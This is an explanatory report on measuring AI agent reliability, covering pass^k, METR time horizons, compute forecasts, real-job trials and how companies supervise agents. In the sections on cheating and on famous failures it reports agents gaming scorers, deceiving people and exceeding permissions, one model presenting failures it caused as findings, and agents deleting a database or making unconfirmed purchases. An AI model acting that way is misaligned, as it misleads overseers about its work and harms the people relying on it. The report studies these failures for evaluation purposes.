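An average score counts a lucky success the same as a dependable one. Researchers can set a stricter standard by requiring an agent to succeed on every attempt, or by measuring how long a task can get before the agent's success rate falls below a set level. They mostly use both approaches to compare commercial models, so the results isolate the effect of scale no better than the Princeton study did. But the results do show how much measured progress depends on the standard, and one forecast uses task length to estimate the effect of training compute.

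### Success on every attempt

When Yao and colleagues first measured pass^k on τ-bench in 2024, GPT-4o, then a leading agent, completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt. It completed fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks on all eight attempts.

The original τ-bench had 115 retail tasks as well as its airline tasks. Its successor, τ²-bench, added 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated customer can also use tools, as in a technical support call. *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents to work with users, describes this setup as more realistic. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that τ-bench does not disrupt the agent's working conditions, whereas the Princeton study did so by making tools fail.

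If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, an agent's pass^k would be its single-attempt success rate, p, raised to the power k. The closer its actual pass^k is to p, the more its results depend on the task and the less on luck.

Rabanser and colleagues published enough data on the 26 checked airline tasks to calculate pass^3 almost exactly. GPT-5.2 completed 12 or 13 of the tasks on all three runs, and GPT-5.5 completed 18 or 19. The number of tasks that the agent failed every time fell from seven or eight to two or three, but the number with mixed results fell only from six to five. The test is small, though, and part of the gain may come from extra inference compute, because GPT-5.2 ran without reasoning.

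Agents are much less dependable on tasks near the limit of their ability. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) introduced XiangqiBench, which tests agents at xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and gave 12 models three attempts at each case. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 22.1% of attempts but solved only 5.9% of the cases all three times. The published percentages fit a set of 119 cases, of which the model solved 7 three times, 19 twice, 20 once and 73 never. If one attempt at a case succeeded, another attempt at the same case succeeded only about half the time.

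| Model and test | Success on one attempt (p) | Success on all three, if attempts were independent and tasks equally hard (p³) | Actual success on all three (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench airline | 60.3% | 22% | 46–50% |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench airline | 79.5% | 50% | 69–73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, XiangqiBench | 22.1% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, XiangqiBench with restricted observation | 14.0% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
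| GPT-5.5, XiangqiBench | 9.0% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

In the airline test, GPT-5.5 solved 23 or 24 tasks at least once and 18 or 19 of them every time. In the xiangqi test, it solved 21 cases at least once but only three of them every time. Whether a model can repeat a success seems to depend as much on the kind of work as on the model.

CAR-bench, which Kirmayr and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses repeated runs to test an in-car assistant that has 58 connected tools and must obey 19 policies. *TRACE* (2026), which uses CAR-bench to test a method for making agents more consistent, measures inconsistency as pass@k minus pass^k. When k is the total number of runs, this gap is the share of tasks with mixed results. The gap has the same weakness as outcome consistency, because it is small for a model that almost always fails. On XiangqiBench it would be 33 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro but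 under one point for DeepSeek V3.2, which succeeded once in 357 attempts.

Some of the variation comes from the details agents enter into their tools. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 tasks, such as scheduling and data retrieval, and ran each task ten times. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents scored 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order but only 0.69 for giving those tools the same inputs. For example, an agent might open the calendar every time but book a different hour. These differences aren't always errors, since two wordings of a search can find the same record. But a company that checks only which tools an agent used would miss much of the inconsistency.

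### How METR measures task length

METR's time horizon raises the bar by making tasks longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. For most tasks, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it relies on estimates. An AI agent then makes six separate attempts at each task. Some agents cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, so METR searches the runs for signs of cheating and has several people review the suspicious ones.

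METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × ln(H₅₀ / t)

Here H₅₀ is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H₅₀, the right side is zero and p is 50%. At 80% success the odds are four to one, so the 80% horizon is

H₈₀ = H₅₀ / 4^(1/β)

If β is 0.8, the 50% horizon is about 5.7 times as long as the 80% horizon. A smaller β makes the curve flatter and widens the gap.

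A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

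If an agent had a 50% chance of completing each of those tasks on any attempt, six attempts would have produced mixed results on about 97% of the tasks and six successes on under 2%. GPT-5 succeeded all six times on about a third, which is far closer to what would happen if it always completed some tasks and always failed the others. Task length alone does not show which tasks are in that third.

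### The 50% and 80% horizons

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for six models, using METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column gives the ratio of the two horizons.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5.4 |
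| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 |

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon varies between models but has no clear trend. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, lists METR's original 80% horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes, which gives a ratio of 5.5. METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar. It currently estimates that the 50% horizon of the best models has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

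Reliability on tasks of any fixed length is rising, even though a constant ratio means the 80% horizon never catches up with the 50% horizon. According to METR's curve, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a human 49 minutes. The early Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon about 21 times as long as these tasks, and the ratio of its two horizons implies that β is about 0.8. Its odds of success on the same tasks are therefore 21^0.8, or nearly 12 to 1, which is about 92%. The failure rate fell from 20% to 8% in about five months, although the ratio between the horizons hardly changed.

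Each time both horizons double, the odds of success on a task of fixed length rise by a factor of 2^β, or about 1.7. Going from 80% to 99% success means multiplying the odds by about 25, which takes nearly six doublings. At 129 days per doubling, that would take about two years, if the curve still holds at such high success rates.

A stricter threshold can also change which model looks best. Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.4-fold. Part of that difference may come from the curve-fitting method. METR (2026) notes that the curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit the top and bottom of the range separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the model does no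 worse on short ones.

GPT-5.4 may have done worse than an older model on the same tasks. Both of its horizons were shorter than those of GPT-5.2, released three months earlier, and the 80% horizon fell from 66 to 54 minutes. The intervals overlap almost completely, so the newer model could be worse, better or no different. Still, these results would not have supported a company's decision to replace GPT-5.2 in the expectation that GPT-5.4 would reliably complete longer tasks.

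For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Metavert reports that METR put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%, and judged that internal models had probably reached at least 16 hours for 50% and three to four hours for 80%.

By November 2026, METR had published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the horizon at 50% success were still five or six times the horizon at 80%, as is usual, a 40-hour horizon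 at 50% would correspond to about seven or eight hours at 80%. Faisal adds that no model met the required standard on work that needs judgement and has no easily checked answer.

### How firm are the horizons?

The trend is better established than the horizon of any one model. METR has few long tasks, and it often has to guess how long they would take people. In January 2026, it expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31 (METR, 2026).

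The new collection raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Because horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it had no strict rule for choosing them. In March, METR (2026) discussed the effect of modelling assumptions and the correction of a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

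*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a single new result. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been too conservative, but did not take the 12-hour figure literally because the interval was so wide.

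Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects the horizons much more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in those times. No variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired stronger experts for harder tasks and so underestimated the length of those tasks, but this possibility remains untested.

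Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also represent unequal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, and difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

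At 50% success, models have already crossed this easy stretch. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. At 80% success, the best models were still in that stretch in mid-2025, when GPT-5 reached 25 minutes. Some of the rapid growth in these periods may reflect the choice of scale more than a gain in ability, but that is not true of the later rise from 49 minutes to 3.1 hours.

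Cheating is now a bigger problem than statistical uncertainty in measuring some models. On tasks that take people more than eight hours, reviewers for the *Frontier Risk Report* rejected at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successes, according to Metavert. METR could not produce a reliable estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its 50% horizon would be about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

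A run that fools the scorer is worse than an open failure for anyone who depends on the work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. A high pass^k or a long horizon is therefore only as trustworthy as the method used to check the work.

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found that they were similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons with the length of real research tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated horizons were 33 times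 as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had not measured the models directly, so Naam estimated their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that conversion could account for part of the discrepancy.

### Beyond 80%

An 80% success rate is too low for much unsupervised work. METR says in its note on limitations that some tasks with serious, hard-to-detect mistakes are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because its tasks cannot be used to measure one reliably.

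METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, but its whole collection contains only 228. The estimate agrees with a standard statistical rule. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰), so a perfect record on 300 tasks is just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. The tasks would also have to be varied enough to include the unusual cases that make agents fail in practice.

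Measuring a 99% time horizon would require tasks that are almost free of errors. If 2% of them had a faulty answer key or an impossible requirement, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. The same faults would hardly affect a 50% horizon. Many of the tasks would also need to be very short, and it is hard to design such tasks and to time people on them accurately.

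Extending the existing curve can't replace this data, because the result depends on the formula used. METR's formula would give the early Mythos Preview a 99% horizon of between three and four minutes, while the half-life model, starting from the same 50% horizon, would give about 15 minutes. No measurement can yet show which estimate is more accurate.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That similarity is weaker evidence than it appears, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve. An agent might also fail a small share of tasks regardless of their length, for example by misreading instructions. Such failures could keep its success rate below 99% even on very short tasks while its 50% and 80% horizons kept growing.

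### Task length and training compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask how slower compute growth would affect time horizons. They assume that the 50% horizon, Y, depends on effective training compute, the product of training compute C and algorithmic quality A. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, and that the compute available for experiments limits how fast algorithms improve.

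From 2019 to 2025, both compute and the time horizon grew at roughly constant rates. Under these assumptions, that pattern implies a power law:

Y ∝ (A × C)^γ

It also implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute growth halves, the horizon's growth halves too, because developers have less compute for training and also discover better algorithms more slowly. When the contribution of human researchers is included, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

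To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share nearly the same training methods, so this is one of the few estimates of how scale alone affects task length. A single γ of about 0.45 fitted both families fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. At that value, ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

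This increase in horizon can be converted into reliability at a fixed task length. If β is about 0.8, as for the early Mythos Preview, a 2.8-fold longer horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by about 2.3. Mertens and colleagues found almost the same factor, 2.2, for ten times the compute on a test of knowledge and reasoning. A 10,000-fold increase in compute would multiply the odds by about 28, raising a success rate of 50% to roughly 97%. The calculation applies the steepness of one recent model's curve to older families, so its close agreement with the 2.2 figure may be partly luck.

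The evidence for γ is thin. It comes from two model families, which Whitfill and colleagues do not regard as decisive. They inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does. At the largest sizes, extra compute also lengthened the horizon by less than the power law predicts. This was partly because the larger Llama models did not get more training text to match their size, but a slight shortfall remained after an adjustment for that.

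The same value of γ leads to an estimate of algorithmic progress:

growth of ln A = (growth of ln Y) / γ − growth of ln C

Any growth in the horizon that extra compute cannot explain must come from better methods. The estimated gain from these is about 3.5 times a year, close to the older estimate of threefold from language-model loss. Unlike the older estimate, this one includes post-training. However, its 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 37 times a year, and it depends on γ being the same for leading models as for the two families.

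The estimated algorithmic gain also depends on how fast the horizon is growing. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a doubling time of seven months implies an algorithmic gain of roughly threefold a year. With the newer doubling time of 131 days, the same formula gives 14- to 18-fold. Either methods have improved much faster since 2023, or part of the growth comes from something the formula leaves out, such as longer reasoning on each task.

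Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach 50% success on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80% success on them seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon starts further behind, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the bend in the line is real, the delays are longer still, and AI would reach 50% success on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

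Progress so far has been faster than these dates implied. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, task horizons would have grown from GPT-5's just over two hours to a 40-hour week around the beginning of 2028. According to Faisal, leading models got there in 2026. This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the forecast, but it does not test the link between compute and task length, because the slowdown in compute growth had not yet begun.

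## What working systems and their users show

Most of the tests described so far use tasks with a known answer and an automatic score. An employer usually has neither, and must decide whether finished work is good enough to use. Several groups have tried to measure AI by that standard, either by giving models tasks from real jobs or by studying the agents that companies already run.

### Epoch AI's own work

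*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a trial in which models attempt tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch AI grades the results by hand against the criteria it applies to employees. A model's score is the share of criteria it meets, and only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely delegate the task to the model.

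Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an experiment in which Anson Ho tried to get the best agents of early 2026 to do his work. They failed every task, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on a trial that grew out of this experiment, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in October 2026. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

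*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November on six newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a company choosing between them by index score would have had no reason to prefer Fable 5.2.

Another employer might find the opposite. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design, even though it did badly at software engineering.

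Some of the failures in Epoch AI's trial would be hard for an employer to notice. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, despite receiving many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. In November, Hong found that models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for their ability to check their own work.

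The finding that no model passed any task partly reflects how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It had removed a basic chart-making task from the October trial because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps dropping tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will always make models look unready. The employee standard is also high, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

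An average of 82% can be far from acceptable work. If a task has 20 criteria and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it meets all 20 only about 2% of the time. It would need about a 96.6% chance on each to have an even chance of meeting them all. Real criteria are not independent, but a larger test has produced a similar result. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published results on 91 office tasks that involve thousands of disorganised files. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of criteria, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks.

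### Would a client or maintainer accept it?

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with that of a paid professional, and count the project as automated if the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results for newer models.

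Cognition, which sells coding agents, designed a similar test for software. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that models can already write correct code, so the benchmark measures whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent works alone on a real problem in an open-source project. Its solution must pass hidden tests and meet criteria that a maintainer wrote, which cover side effects on other features, style and the project's conventions. Epoch AI did not have enough information to judge the quality of version 1.1. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026.

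Open-source code is public, so models may have seen some of it in training. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) avoids this problem by using code licensed from private companies, with tasks such as fixing billing or calculating taxes. It has only ten tasks, but each was run eight times with each of eight combinations of model and agent software, for a total of 640 scored runs.

| Test | Best model | Result |
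|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% of projects |
| Real-SWE, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 38.8% of runs |
| FrontierCode 2.0, November 2026 (Anthropic's comparison) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |

When the Remote Labor Index first appeared, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects. The best agent now automates 15.8%, about six times as many, partly because of better agent software around the models. Evaluators still reject its work on 84.2% of projects, down from 97.5%.

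The Real-SWE figure corresponds to 31 successes in 80 runs. With only ten tasks, each task that an agent always solves adds ten percentage points to that agent's score, and a different set of companies could easily give a different result.

### How companies run their agents

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents that organisations were already using. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, and based their main results on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and almost half said it ran fewer than five.

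Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams laid out the sequence of their agents' work in advance. One agent, for example, helps clinicians get insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing medical necessity and identifying risks, always in that order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment with strict automatic checks. Other teams gave agents read-only access, so an agent investigating a fault could write a report for an engineer but not change the running system.

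People also do most of the checking. Among the 31 respondents who described how they evaluated their agents, 74% relied on human judgement and 52% used a language model as a judge, often alongside people. Two of the interviewed teams had a model rate its confidence in each response, sent low-confidence responses to experts and checked a random sample of the rest. But in the Princeton study, the stated confidence of some of the newest models barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

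Pan and colleagues conclude that these teams make agents reliable mainly through the design of the system around the model. A better model can even make an existing system worse. Some teams had tuned their instructions and tests to one model's behaviour, and kept that model running alongside its successor because the upgrade broke their workflows.

The sample came largely from the researchers' own professional networks and covers only agents good enough to deploy, so it doesn't measure how many projects companies abandoned. The teams were also using models that are now old, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, and the tasks that agents can complete have since become many times longer. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

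Google DeepMind provided a more recent figure in October 2026, as Decrypt reported. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The figure does not separate giving direction, such as choosing which feature to build, from correcting mistakes, so it is not an error rate. It does show that AI wrote most of the code without doing most of the job alone.

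### More code than products

Studies of programmers also find larger gains in activity than in finished work. *Evolving with AI* (2026) combined a survey of developers with logs from their programming software. About 82% of respondents said AI tools had made them more productive. The number of characters AI users typed rose by 587 a month, compared with 75 for non-users, but more typing doesn't necessarily produce better software.

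Demirer, Yang and Musolff (2026) compared developers' use of AI tools with their commits (saved changes to code), projects and releases. According to the summary in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), the gains were smaller for projects and releases than for commits. More new applications appeared in software marketplaces, but people's total use of applications did not rise to match.

One reason releases may rise only slightly is that writing code is only part of making a product. If coding takes 30% of the time and AI makes it five times faster, the whole job takes 76% as long as before. Even if AI wrote perfect code instantly, the job would still take 70% as long. A small rise in releases is therefore weak evidence that the code is unreliable.

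Unreliability can still contribute, because somebody has to review the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a software company that set out in June 2025 to double, within a year, the number of changes each engineer merged. The company placed no limits on engineers' use of AI tools, so the study treats its results as an upper bound on what a typical firm could expect. Human review became the bottleneck. Code that needed less scrutiny would ease that bottleneck, but it would not shorten the time spent deciding what to build or finding customers.

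### Users' worries and famous failures

Anthropic interviewed about 81,000 users of its Claude models about their hopes and fears for AI, and they mentioned unreliability more often than any other worry. Their answers deserve some weight because people who use AI regularly see its mistakes first-hand, but the number who worry about errors doesn't measure how often errors occur. Worry could even grow as models improve, if people begin to trust them with work where mistakes do more harm.

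Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that the gaps were no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. This agrees with Epoch AI's trial, where models did better at clearly defined work than at work requiring judgement.

The incidents that Rabanser and colleagues used to motivate their study are much cruder:

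- In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to make changes.
- OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, spent $31.43 on groceries without asking the user to confirm the purchase.
- New York City's chatbot for business owners gave advice that would have led them to break the law.

These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because nobody has published the number of comparable tasks that went well. Suppose agents cause 100 serious incidents in a million tasks one year and 300 in 30 million the next. Incidents have tripled, but the failure rate has fallen tenfold, from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. Counts of incidents also depend on what people report, and a deleted database is more likely to be reported than a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, which may go unnoticed.

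The first two failures also depended on the agents' permissions. An agent cannot delete a live database without permission to do so, however poor its judgement. Fewer incidents of this kind could therefore result from better models or simply from tighter controls.

### Other reasons for limited autonomy

*AI's Reliability Gap* links the slow automation of office work to unreliable AI, but companies might limit agents' autonomy for other reasons. They may be slow to reorganise, fear legal liability, find agents too expensive, or lack a good way to give them the background knowledge employees have.

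Liability does not seem to be the main obstacle for the developers that Pan and colleagues surveyed. When asked for their top priority, 38% chose core technical performance, 17% compliance and 3% governance. But core technical performance includes robustness and the ability to serve many users as well as reliability. The respondents built agents, and their companies' lawyers might have answered differently. The main results would also leave out any project that lawyers stopped before it reached a pilot.

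The cost of running models mattered little to most of the teams interviewed, because the models saved the time of expensive staff such as doctors and senior engineers. That may have changed with newer models. Kan and colleagues write that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. The cost of checking an agent's work, however, would fall if the agent made fewer mistakes.

Slow reorganisation plays some part. Five of the 20 interviewed teams had to limit what their agent could do, or where they used it, because of existing software and security rules. But this cannot easily explain why Google DeepMind's engineers still steer most code changes, since the company builds its own models and has strong reasons to use them.

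Missing context better explains some failures. A new employee would also struggle with a company's billing system on the first day. But more detailed instructions do not always help. The Technology Policy Institute's *From Simple to Impossible How Task Complexity Limits AI Research Assistants* (2025) tested agents on gathering and analyzing social science data, and found that success depended on the complexity of the task, not on how specific the instructions were. Claude models' failure rate on the simplest task fell from 76% to 4% in a year, but even the best agents could not reliably complete some data-gathering jobs that take a person under a minute.

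Unreliability is therefore probably one cause of limited autonomy, but these studies cannot show how much it contributes. The causes also overlap, because if a company's agent rarely makes mistakes, the company has less to fear from liability and more reason to reorganise around the agent.

### Why cheap checking matters

AI has done things that seem impossible for an unreliable system. Recent agents can complete some software tasks that take a person a working week. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Claude Fable 5.2 built a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. One wrong essential step makes a long proof useless, so success might seem to require an almost perfect model.

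A model that is wrong most of the time can still produce a dependable proof if a dependable program checks it. In Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, a small program verifies that each step follows from earlier ones. When an argument fails, the model can try again many times. The failed attempts use computing time but don't end up in the finished proof.

The same reasoning explains where companies can use unreliable agents profitably. Suppose each attempt costs *g* to produce and *v* to check, and succeeds with independent probability *p*. If the checker never makes a mistake, then

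average cost of an accepted result = (g + v) / p

The table gives the cost when an attempt costs $2, using invented prices for the two kinds of check.

| Success per attempt | With a one-cent automatic check | With a $100 expert review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40.20 | $2,040 |
| 50% | $4.02 | $204 |
| 90% | $2.23 | $113 |

If a person could do the work for $500, the agent with the automatic check would be cheaper even at a 5% success rate. With expert review, the agent would have to succeed more than about 20% of the time to be cheaper. Reliability is worth most where checking is expensive, since raising the success rate from 5% to 90% saves $38 per result with the automatic check and over $1,900 with expert review.

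Software is harder to check than mathematics but easier to check than most office work. Programmers can compile code and run tests within minutes, an advantage that Pan and colleagues describe as rare among the agents they studied. By contrast, the developers of the insurance agent may learn of a mistake only when a payment goes wrong or a patient's approval is late. OpenAI promotes GPT-6 Astra for jobs such as updating customer records, where a wrong entry may look just like a right one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer.

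Skilled users can check a model's work themselves with fairly little effort. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks. Its writers concluded that the model belonged to a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". They knew enough about software to recognise bad work quickly, whereas a customer who could not read code would have had to accept much more of it unchecked.

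Automatic checks also cover only what somebody thought to specify. *The Customer Is the Builder* cites a physicist supervising a coding agent who found that a calculation was physically invalid although it had passed its numerical tests. FrontierCode exists because code can pass every test and still be unfit to merge. Even a formal proof needs some human judgement, since a computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions but not that the definitions express what mathematicians meant. After an OpenAI model proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question in mathematical physics, physicists appointed by the company examined and affirmed the computer-checked version. Linford's *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written proof.

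Checking also has to come before any harm is done. Tests on a copy of a database can catch a faulty command without harming the original, but catching it after an agent has deleted the original is much less useful. This is why the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed often let agents propose an action and had a person approve it.

Progress on tasks whose results are easy to check may not carry over to other work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found that frontier agents struggled to conduct research without a fixed target, though it used a small sample and presented its findings as tentative. There is no quick test of whether a research question was worth asking. A model can improve at proofs and programs by trying many times and keeping what works, but the first clear sign that a research plan or business strategy has failed may come months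 after someone has acted on it.
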